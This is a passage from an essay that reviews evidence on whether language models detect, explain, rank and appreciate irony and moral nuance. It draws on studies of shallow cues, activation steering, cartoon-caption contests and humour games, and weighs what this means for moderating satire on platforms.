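Suppose a tenant writes, "So glad the landlord is taking the mould seriously. He's sent us a scented candle." One system has learned to call posts ironic when they contain "So glad" and "seriously", and another when they contain "scented candle".

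| Version of the post | Right answer | System that goes by "So glad … seriously" | System that goes by "scented candle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original | Ironic | Ironic | Ironic |
| "We told the landlord about the mould. A scented candle has arrived, so that's sorted." | Ironic | Sincere | Ironic |
| "So glad the landlord is taking the mould seriously. He's sent us a surveyor." | Sincere | Ironic | Sincere |
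| "So glad my sister is taking my birthday seriously. She's sent us a scented candle." | Sincere | Ironic | Ironic |

The same method works for a moral case. Someone writes, "My neighbour begged for his car keys and I wouldn't give them back. He was late for work." Keeping the keys was wrong unless the writer had a further reason. One system labels the act wrong in any post that contains "begged" and "wouldn't give them back", and another labels keeping the keys acceptable whenever the post contains "drunk".

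| Version of the post | Right answer | System that goes by "begged … wouldn't give them back" | System that goes by "drunk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| "The man next door needed his car to get to work. I had his keys all morning and refused every time he asked." | Wrong | Acceptable | Wrong |
| The original, but ending "He was blind drunk." | Acceptable | Wrong | Acceptable |
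| The original, but ending "I was blind drunk." | Wrong | Wrong | Acceptable |

In both cases, a system that relies on a telling detail gets the first three versions right and the last one wrong. A tester should therefore count a case as passed only if the system gets all four versions right. Someone guessing would pass one case in 16.

A system might still pass these eight versions by using a more complicated cue, but each new version makes the required cue more complicated. To keep passing, the system would eventually need to recognise patterns that were no longer shallow and that worked like the knowledge that candles don't remove mould, or that a drunk man shouldn't drive.

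Some experiments in earlier sections apply half of this test. Tamás and colleagues changed the meaning but kept nearly all the wording, and o3 did about as well as people. Shaw and colleagues added only irrelevant passages, but models' answers still shifted. The "explicit lie" in the opera story changed only the speaker's purpose, and the models' irony ratings changed little.

The man in the Chinese room would pass every part of this test, so the test gives evidence about shallow cues but does not bear on the claim about experience.

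### Moral concerns inside models

A system can pass a test of this kind for reasons the tester hasn't thought of, so it is worth examining what happens inside the system. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* looked inside 14 models for the five moral concerns, from care to sanctity, that Skorski and Landowska's annotators had marked in texts. Yu, Yi and colleagues began with about 200 short scenarios for each concern, and a similar number in which someone merely broke a social convention.

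To find "care", they had a model read every scenario and recorded its activations at the last token. They averaged the activations for the care scenarios, averaged those for a comparison set, and subtracted one from the other:

*v* = average(care scenarios) − average(comparison scenarios).

The result, *v*, is a direction in the space of possible activations. After scaling it to a length of 1, the researchers could score any new text by computing *v* · *h*, where *h* is the list of activations the text produces. A high score means the model's internal state resembles the one the care scenarios produced.

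They checked the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. The models saw only the posts. All five directions separated the posts in all seven models that had learned only to predict text. Later training strengthened some directions and weakened others but didn't create them.

The separation was real but modest. At the layer where it was greatest, the two sets of scores were 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations apart. If the scores form bell curves of equal width, a post that expresses the concern would outscore a comparison post about 55% of the time at 0.16 and only about 69% of the time at 0.71, compared with 50% by chance. A moderator couldn't rely on such scores to classify individual posts.

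To find out whether the models use these directions, the researchers added some of *v* to the activations while a model was running:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*.

A positive α pushes the model towards the concern, and a negative α pushes it away. The models then filled in a standard questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers moved in the expected direction and roughly in proportion to α. The researchers also broke the directions down into narrower features. In one Llama model, some of the care features responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. Boosting ten such features usually changed the answers at least as much as boosting the whole direction.

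These results count against the idea that models produce moral language with nothing systematic behind it. They don't show that the models judge posts by these concerns, because the researchers measured the effect mainly on a questionnaire about general values. The direction for care may also represent a subject, such as people getting hurt, more than a judgement that hurting them is wrong. Steering the models along these directions also changed their answers about political ideology, in line with the known link between conservatism and concern for loyalty, authority and sanctity. The steering may have made the models imitate a different sort of person.

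Researchers could narrow these possibilities by combining this method with the surface-and-meaning test. In the story about the car keys, they could check whether the activations differ in the right way between "He was blind drunk" and "I was blind drunk", and whether altering the activations reverses the verdict on the post.

### Figurative language in people and models

Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared how people and models interpret sarcasm, idioms, jokes and slang. They wrote or collected 240 short sentences, half of them altered to remove the sarcasm, idiom, joke or slang. "I love your shirt, for now" became "I love your shirt", and "bite the bullet" became "eat the bullet". A group of 211 students and several models rated the sentences from 1 to 10 on 40 questions,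 such as how sarcastic, loud or concerning each one was.

The researchers compared the ratings in two ways. For what they call surface similarity, they averaged the ratings for a whole category, such as sarcastic sentences, and calculated how closely the models' 40 averages matched people's. For representational similarity, they treated each sentence as a list of 40 ratings and measured the distance between every two sentences, *a* and *b*:

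distance = √((*a*₁ − *b*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *b*₂)² + … + (*a*₄₀ − *b*₄₀)²).

They then checked whether sentences that were close together for people were also close together for the model. The table gives the overall correlations for prompts that asked for a rating and a one-sentence reason.

| Model | Surface similarity | Representational similarity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.71 | 0.65 |
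| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Bollepally and colleagues suggest that models can give answers similar to people's while organising meaning differently. But both their measures, average ratings and representational similarity, are calculated from the same ratings, and neither uses the models' activations. Despite its name, representational similarity compares patterns in the models' answers, so it can't show what happens inside them. It is usually stricter than comparing averages, because averaging hides mistakes. If people rate one sarcastic remark 8 for hurtfulness and another 4, while a model rates them 4 and 8, the averages are the same even though the model has misjudged both remarks.

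The size of the gap between models and people is also uncertain. The researchers split the students into two groups to see how well people matched each other, but they give two ranges for the result, 0.95 to 1.00 and 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-4's category scores, between 0.60 and 0.85, fall well short of the first range but overlap with the second. Each sentence also had about 28 human raters on average, so their individual quirks partly cancelled out, while each model rated it only once per prompt.

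The results for sarcasm vary too much between models to support a general conclusion. Llama's representational similarity to people was almost zero with the simpler prompt, while the newer Gemma 4 31B reached 0.71 with the more detailed one. Larger Gemma models weren't consistently closer to people across the other categories. The sentences also had no context, which makes it hard to tell whether "I love your shirt" is sincere.

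### How much of the gap remains

Sceptics who think models rely on shallow cues can cite many examples, including moral verdicts that shift with a pronoun or a foul smell. Beckmann and Queloz concede that even broad success can't show whether a model used a unifying principle or many shortcuts. They also report an experiment in which researchers removed the parts of a model that mattered only for particular inputs. The model got worse at reciting text and at answering questions from memory, which suggests that some of its apparent knowledge was recitation.

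Defenders can point out that the same model kept most of its ability to reason logically. The Othello and addition experiments are also counterexamples to the claim that models *only* use shallow cues. Those models were small, but researchers have found reusable mechanisms in large ones too, including one that helps plan a poem. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reviews studies in which models solve tasks that once seemed to require humanlike cognition, and others in which they fail in ways humans don't. The general claim is therefore false, but a model's verdict on a particular post may still rest on a shallow cue.

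In the debate over the lack of contact, some sceptics have moved from asking what models can learn to asking what they can mean. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, which LLMs can't plausibly have. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) shares Sparrow and Flenady's view, drawn from Brandom, that a speaker must be answerable for its claims. He says no behaviour could show that a model meets this condition, because the condition concerns the model's position among people, not its abilities.

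Defenders can reply that a moderator's job is mainly to interpret other people's words. Bender and Koller define understanding as working out a speaker's intent, and the models that Guo and colleagues tested did this better than people on average. Bender and Koller might answer that the models only described the intent, but a person answering a questionnaire also only describes it. Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain knowledge from outputs that strictly mean nothing. The lack of contact therefore matters less for judging posts than it first appears. The information a model most often lacks is about the particular stranger who wrote the post, and a human moderator usually lacks it too.

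There has been little progress on whether models experience anything. Sceptics can accept every finding about what models do and still agree with Searle that a program alone is never enough to produce a mind. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, add that fluent language makes people perceive a mind whether or not there is one, much as people see faces in clouds. Models have also learned from many human descriptions of feelings, so a model's description of its distress at a cruel post is little evidence that it feels any.

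Defenders argue that if consciousness depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of, a machine could be conscious. They can cite an experiment, described by Fenoglio, in which a researcher inserted a known concept into a model's activations and asked the model what it noticed. The models showed some awareness of their internal states, but it was limited and very unreliable. This is evidence of self-monitoring, which a system might have without feeling anything. Freire and colleagues separate the capacity to feel from the capacity to plan, communicate and act, and nearly all the evidence about models concerns the second. Whether a system needs to feel depends on the task. Véliz thinks moral judgement requires feeling, and some philosophers think appreciating a joke does too, but a system could tell the candle from the surveyor without it.

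## What it would take to appreciate irony

A council closes a town's only library, and someone posts a photograph of the boarded-up door with the words "Finally, some quiet in the library." Ruth, who lives nearby, can explain the post, but she doesn't find it funny. She understands that libraries are kept quiet so that people can read, and that this one is quiet because nobody can read there any more. She also understands that the writer is mocking the council, which called the closure an improvement.

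She has recognised the irony, because she knows it is there and what it conveys. To appreciate it, she would also have to grasp how good it is and respond to that, and on some accounts enjoy it. She may not know enough to appreciate it. If she had heard the council leader promise "quieter study spaces" a week earlier, the post might seem much sharper. Her taste may differ from the writer's, so that she finds the joke too obvious. Or she may be too depressed for anything to amuse her at the moment.

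Suppose instead that Ruth is the librarian who has just lost her job. She isn't amused, but she thinks the post is brilliant and sends it to everyone she knows. It would be odd to say she doesn't appreciate it. The philosopher Ted Cohen thought that people who aren't amused by a joke needn't be deficient in any way, according to *Comedy is no laughing matter*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of his book on jokes.

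### Six conditions

Appreciation can therefore be defined more or less strictly. The table lists six possible conditions for it, roughly in order of how demanding they are, with a way to test each on the library post.

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Detecting the irony | Tell the post apart from a sincere remark by someone who hated the noise, and from a lie by the council's press office |
| Identifying its target and attitude | Say that it attacks the council, not librarians or readers, and that the writer is angry |
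| Explaining why it works | Point out, without hints, that the closure obeys a library's rule while defeating its purpose |
| Ranking better and worse examples | Prefer it to "Great job, council!" |
| Producing apt irony and knowing when not to | Write an equally good line about a closed swimming pool, but leave it out of a letter to the staff who lost their jobs |
| Being amused or moved by it | No agreed test |

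The order isn't strict, since many people laugh at jokes they can't explain.

### Finding the target and explaining the joke

Models detect most of the irony in short stories, though they tend to call lies ironic as well. In *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026) tested whether models can identify the target of irony. They collected articles from *The Onion* and its Australian counterpart, *The Betoota Advocate*, and asked models which real event, person or phenomenon each article satirised, and how. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, marked the answers from 1 to 5.

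On 100 Australian articles, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.48 for identifying the target. Four small open models averaged 2.03 or less on a larger set. They often repeated the invented characters and events as fact, like the congressman who believed in *The Onion*'s "Abortionplex". With a prompt that separated what the narrator says from what the author means, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 4.94 for the author's meaning. The small models also described the narrator poorly. Llama 3.1 called most of the narrators naive, and Mistral called most of the same narrators mad.

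The high scores mean Gemini found almost nothing wrong with the answers, but it had no verified information about the events behind the articles. The three researchers checked 50 answers from one small model themselves. They agreed well with one another about the targets but poorly about the quality of the explanations.

Narad, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Which LLMs Get the Joke?*, tested explanations more strictly. They took about 300 captioned cartoons, many from the *New Yorker* caption contest, and listed the points that a correct explanation of each must include, 499 in all. In one cartoon, a shark with a person standing on its back asks another shark, "How about some help carrying the groceries?" A correct explanation must mention that the sharks regard the person as groceries, which only 40% of the models did.

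OpenAI's o3 did best, covering 87.5% of the points overall and just under 60% of the 100 hardest. The researchers chose those 100 because models most often missed them, which partly explains the low score. No model explained that an elf who describes a message from Santa as "way, way beyond jolly" is complaining about an advance from the boss. Narad and colleagues say that several of the hard cases are easy for people, but they give no human score. The scores are slightly too high, because the model that marked the explanations passed about 15% of those that human experts had failed.

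Models whose reasoning training covered only subjects such as mathematics and coding explained the jokes better than the same models without that training. Explaining a joke seems to depend largely on following connections between ideas. We would not expect practice at mathematics to make someone find jokes funnier, so explaining a joke well is weak evidence of finding it funny.

### Choosing the funnier joke

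The *New Yorker* caption contest has become the standard test of whether models can rank jokes. Every week the magazine publishes a cartoon without a caption, readers send in more than 6,000 captions, and other readers vote on how funny they are. In 2023 Jack Hessel and colleagues used it to test whether models could match captions to cartoons, choose the funnier of two captions and explain the joke, and the models did much worse than people.

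Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, found that AI systems had improved much more at explaining cartoon captions than at ranking them. A humour expert judged that over 85% of the explanations by OpenAI's o1-preview captured the joke. But when GPT-4o had to choose between a caption from the top ten and one ranked about 1,000th, it was right only 67.3% of the time, even when given those explanations. Telling it to answer as a lawyer, a literature student or a famous cartoon editor made little difference. Training it on 5,580 pairs of captions with voters' preferences raised its score to 82.4%.

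Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, used the same kind of comparison. They also trained a model, IRS-72B, on written reasoning about what is out of place in a cartoon and how a caption makes sense of it. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge chose the caption that voters preferred, where guessing would score 50%.

| Study and judge | Top ten or about 1,000th | 30s or 300s |
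|---|---|---|
| Zhou: five experts, average | 78.0 | 61.6 |
| Zhou: best expert | 85.3 | 68.0 |
| Zhou: GPT-4o, prompted | 67.3 | 53.9 |
| Zhou: GPT-4o, trained on votes | 82.4 | 63.2 |
| Vural: one expert | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| Vural: 21 non-experts | 54.7 | 52.3 |
| Vural: o3 | 69.1 | 54.6 |
| Vural: IRS-72B | 62.6 | 50.9 |

The best expert was Bob Mankoff, the former *New Yorker* cartoon editor who created the contest. The comparison with GPT-4o isn't exact, because the experts judged fewer pairs and saw the drawings, while the models read descriptions of them.

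In the harder comparison, the expert in the study by Vural and colleagues chose the voters' favourite less often than chance. The same expert got every answer right in another test, which used captions that had reached the final, but someone who follows the contest may have remembered some of them. Vural and colleagues think that experts value originality and craft, while voters prefer jokes that more people can enjoy. If so, a model that has learned what is popular can outscore a judge with excellent taste.

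Models do worse at predicting what a particular person will find funny. *Cards Against Humanity* is a party game in which players complete a sentence with the funniest of several, often obscene, cards. In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, nearly 5,000 rounds that people had already played online. From the ten cards in each round, the models chose the same one as the player between 13% and 18% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 19.1% for a program that went by the cards' popularity. Since only one person had played each round, nobody knows how often two people would have chosen the same card.

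The models agreed with one another more often, in 21% to 45% of rounds. Their choices depended partly on the order of the cards, so this agreement may not reflect a shared sense of humour. DeepSeek favoured the third card, and Grok favoured the last. When the researchers shuffled the same ten cards, no model chose the same card again more than about 63% of the time. Four of the five models also chose jokes about the body much more often than people did.

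*Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) tests language models on Oogiri, a Japanese game of giving funny answers to a prompt. The models' ratings of people's answers correlated only weakly with human ratings. The models also gave high scores to answers that had nothing to do with the prompt, which people consistently found unfunny.

Taste in jokes might still be something that people can put into words and teach. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, studied this with about 384,000 jokes from Reddit and the votes they had received. They trained one model on the jokes themselves and another only on scores for written criteria, such as whether a joke misleads the reader before a reveal. They measured each model's accuracy by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen popular joke above a randomly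 chosen unpopular one. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of the predictable preference that the criteria capture is

share = (AUC from criteria − 0.5) / (AUC from the jokes − 0.5).

If the figures were 0.67 and 0.70, for example, the share would be 0.17 / 0.20, or 85%. Spangher and colleagues were surprised to find about that share for these jokes. But the criteria only work if the judge already knows a good deal. An LLM scored the jokes on each criterion, and telling whether a reveal works takes some sense of humour, or a good imitation of one. Across the humour tasks, simple programs that checked features of the text recovered only about a third of what the written criteria did.

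### Writing irony, and leaving it out

In a 2026 contest called MWAHAHA, people compared jokes by different AI systems and chose the ones they preferred. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) describes the system that came first in English and Chinese. The system generates many different jokes, then uses a model of the audience's preferences to select one. This is a reasonable method, since human comedians also write more jokes than they use, but the quality of the result depends on the selection. The contest ranked systems against one another, so winning it doesn't show that a system is as funny as a person.

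Researchers often use LLMs as judges because human ratings are expensive. *HumorRank* (2026) reports that two LLM judges ranked nine joke-writing models almost identically, with a Kendall correlation of 0.889, which means they disagreed about the order of only two of the 36 pairs of models. But the card game showed that models can agree with one another without agreeing with people. In *HumorGen* (2026), an LLM judge matched the human consensus on 58.3% of pairs of jokes. The people themselves agreed on only 31.7% of the pairs, so there was often little consensus to match.

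*HumorGen* also reports that about 65% of the losing jokes relied on a cliché and 22% explained too much. Overexplaining especially damages irony, because an ironic writer has to leave the attitude unstated. For example, adding "because the council has closed it" to "Finally, some quiet in the library" keeps the criticism but loses most of the humor.

Producing apt irony also means knowing when to leave it out. Deen connects this with Aristotle's account of wit as a virtue between two vices. The buffoon can't resist any chance to be funny, whoever it hurts, while the boor takes offence at everything. *Engagement Undermines Safety* (2025) suggests that a system rewarded for laughs might become a buffoon. It compares serious headlines with satirical ones by three older models. Stereotypes appeared in 8.5% of the serious headlines and 13.8% of GPT-4's satirical ones, and the rate roughly doubled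 with the other two models. People also tended to find the stereotyped headlines funnier. (The study's toxicity scores are harder to interpret, because its classifier rated over 80% of the serious headlines toxic too.)

Since the researchers had asked for satire, those results don't show whether a model would hold back when a joke was out of place. In *Does Not Compute*, Veale describes seeing the time-travel film *Tenet* and emailing a fellow Christopher Nolan fan, "we plan to see it again last week". Gmail marked "last" as a probable mistake. Veale thinks a machine with a sense of irony could recognise the joke, but also warn a user who was about to send one to a large mailing list or to someone who never jokes. A better test would give a model the *Tenet* line with a dozen different recipients and compare its advice with people's.

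### The argument from experience

Even if a machine passed all these tests, many people would still say that it doesn't appreciate irony, because it has never found anything funny. One could support this view with the philosopher Richard Wollheim's "acquaintance principle". Robert Hopkins quotes Wollheim's claim that judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects".

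1. To appreciate a piece of irony, one has to judge its merit for oneself.
2. Such a judgement must rest on first-hand experience of the irony.
3. A machine has no experiences.
4. So a machine can't appreciate irony, however well it predicts what people will enjoy.

Philosophers have defended versions of the premise about first-hand experience since Kant in 1790, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony*. The premise also fits how people talk. If you missed a wedding and a friend says that the best man's speech was hilarious, you can believe it, but it would be odd for you to announce "The speech was hilarious."

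But the principle has critics. In *Acquaintance Principle, imagination, and mental imagery*, Nanay asks why we should read film critics if nothing they say can justify our own judgement of a film. Tooming (2026) notes that philosophers still dispute whether an expert's testimony could be enough to justify such a judgement.

"First-hand experience" can also mean two things. One is that the judge has to encounter the thing itself instead of relying on a report. A model that reads the library post has done this. The models that judged *New Yorker* cartoons from descriptions had not, and this sometimes affected their accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found mistakes in 23.5% of the descriptions that GPT-4o had written, and correcting them raised its accuracy from 70% to 73%.

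Or it may mean that the encounter has to be conscious. Only this version excludes every machine that lacks consciousness, but the wedding example doesn't support it. The example contrasts guests who heard the speech with people who didn't, and all of them are conscious. Someone who wants to exclude machines needs a further reason to think that consciousness makes the guests' judgement better.

Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on seeing aspects, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), may help explain what it would take to appreciate irony. He discusses a drawing that people can see as a duck or as a rabbit. The lines stay the same when a person switches from seeing one animal to seeing the other. He then imagines "aspect-blind" people, who could learn that the drawing serves as a picture of either animal but would never see it change from one to the other. He compares their condition to lacking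 a musical ear.

Irony involves a similar change. "Finally, some quiet in the library" sounds contented until the reader notices the boards on the door, and then it sounds like an accusation. Ruth might know that the sentence has both readings without ever hearing it change from one to the other. On this view, appreciating irony means hearing that change, and no amount of information about the two readings can replace it.

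This describes well what an unamused person may be missing, but it less clearly excludes machines. Wittgenstein also held that we can sensibly attribute some of these experiences only to someone who has mastered certain skills, such as finding their way around a diagram. We recognise a musical ear partly by how a person phrases a melody or winces at a wrong note. If a machine responded to irony with similar skill, we would have some of our usual grounds for saying that it heard the change. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that skill is necessary for the experience but doesn't guarantee it. The defender then has to explain what the experience adds to the appreciation, besides pleasure.

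Cohen, in *Jokes*, suggests that appreciating a joke also brings the listener closer to the teller. He thought that every joke depends on something the audience brings to it. First Things' *Pure Jokes* repeats one of his examples, in which a man refuses to give a beggar money and quotes "Neither a borrower nor a lender be", adding that Shakespeare wrote it. The beggar swears at him and adds, "David Mamet." To get the joke, a listener has to know that Mamet's plays are full of swearing. When the joke succeeds, the teller and the listener discover that they have this background in common, and then they share a response. Cohen calls the result intimacy, a sense of belonging to the same community.

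Machines can supply much of the background knowledge that irony requires. They sometimes miss a reference, as when a model in the study by Vural and colleagues noticed a pun on "plane" but not the allusion to Superman. But a foreigner might miss it too, and both could learn it. It is harder for a machine to share a person's response to a joke. If it says "That's hilarious" but feels nothing, the person who told the joke is mistaken to feel less alone.

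People may not need a shared response to enjoy a joke, though. *A funny companion* (2025) describes an experiment in which people rated jokes and non-jokes labelled as written by a human or an AI. Jokes scored 1.63 points higher than non-jokes when people thought a human had written them and 1.94 points higher when they thought an AI had, but the difference between these two gaps could be chance. The participants could apparently enjoy a joke without believing that its author shared their amusement. Cohen could reply that they enjoyed the jokes but missed the intimacy, which the ratings didn't measure. His account therefore gives a good reason to want a human friend to tell jokes to, but a weaker reason to deny that a machine can grasp how good a joke is.

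### The functional reply

Functionalists define a mental state by the part it plays in thought and behaviour. On this view, someone is amused by the library post if its wit puts them in a state that leads them to dwell on the post, repeat it, prefer it to duller ones and tire of it after many readings. A machine in that state would also be amused, whatever it was made of.

This reply sets a higher standard than it seems to, and current models probably don't meet it. Having a sense of humour depends on what causes a response as well as on the response itself. Someone who kept laughing at whichever card came third would not have much of one, and in the card game the models' responses were partly caused by the order of the cards.

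Researchers could look for better evidence by comparing a model's internal activations for good jokes with those for the same jokes spoiled by a clumsy word. If they found an internal state that responded to the difference, faded when the joke was repeated, and changed the model's choices when they altered that state, the model would have something that worked like amusement. If they looked carefully and found no such state, that would be evidence against amusement on almost any account of what amusement is.

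But finding such a state would not show that being in it feels like anything. A functionalist would say the state is enough for appreciating irony, while someone who agreed with Searle would call it a good imitation. No humour experiment can settle that dispute.

A more direct argument that irony needs consciousness, published in The Conversation, is that an ironic speaker must have a thought and be able to withhold it, and that this gap between inner conviction and outward words is the mark of consciousness. But a poker program can bet heavily on a weak hidden hand, and few people think it is conscious. Irony requires this gap, but the gap can exist without any feeling.

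### What a fair verdict on satire needs

A moderator who judges a satirical post has to detect the irony and identify its target, because nobody can apply Meta's satire exception without knowing whom the post mocks. The moderator also needs some ability to explain the irony. This helps to tell satire from sincere hatred posted with a winking emoji, and a user who appeals deserves a reason they can dispute.

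Moderators usually don't need to rank jokes. A weak joke about a government deserves the same protection as a good one, and a platform that protected only good satire would punish people for lacking talent. Moderators don't need to write irony either, though it helps to know when a joke would hurt someone.

A fair verdict doesn't require amusement. A judge can protect a cartoonist's rights without finding the cartoon funny. Wollheim's principle doesn't imply otherwise, because he explicitly contrasts aesthetic judgements with moral knowledge. Véliz would still say that moral judgement requires the capacity to feel, but someone can have that capacity and find a particular post dull.

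Amusement can even mislead a moderator, because it depends on mood, politics and how often the moderator has seen the joke. The fortieth version of a cartoon in one shift is less funny than the first, but no more hateful. Deen also reports the philosopher John Morreall's warning that the distance humor creates can block compassion. A moderator who laughed at the "two buttons" comment might think too little about the Armenians who would read it.

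A serious objection to leaving feeling out altogether is that platforms sometimes have to weigh the value of satire against its harm, and someone who has never felt its force may undervalue it. The harm of the "two buttons" comment is easy to describe, since descendants of genocide victims may read two vile sentences about their families. Its value is harder to see, because the user could have made much the same point by writing "Turkey denies the genocide and also excuses it". An unfeeling moderator might conclude that the user would lose very little if the picture were removed. People who laughed or winced at it know that the plain sentence would have had less effect. If a moderator made this mistake with every post, satire would gradually disappear from the platform.

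This objection is more about being moved than being amused. Swift's proposal to eat the children of the poor is funny in places, but it is powerful because it makes readers feel horror and shame.

A person can learn the value of something without feeling it. A councillor who has been deaf from birth can find out from residents how much street music matters to them, and vote to allow it. Similarly, people can write a policy for a machine that gives satire a lot of weight and explains why. But the councillor would struggle to say which of two buskers was exceptional, and an unfeeling moderator might have the same trouble recognizing a post forceful enough to justify an unusual risk. Written criteria could help, as they did with the jokes on Reddit, although votes for a joke are a poor measure of the value of political satire.

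Researchers can test whether a given machine undervalues satire. They could write pairs of posts that repeat the same offensive words about the same people, one a forceful satire and the other a feeble one. They could then ask people and the machine how much harm each post would have to do before a platform should remove it. If people tolerated more harm from the forceful satire and the machine made no distinction, the objection would be right about that machine. The humour experiments don't answer this question because they measure which joke people prefer, not how much harm they would tolerate for its sake.

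A machine that feels nothing might also underestimate how much a post hurts, and we have no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. When a verdict depends on weighing the force of the satire against the hurt it causes, a platform should let people decide, including some who can feel the satire and some who belong to the group it might hurt.
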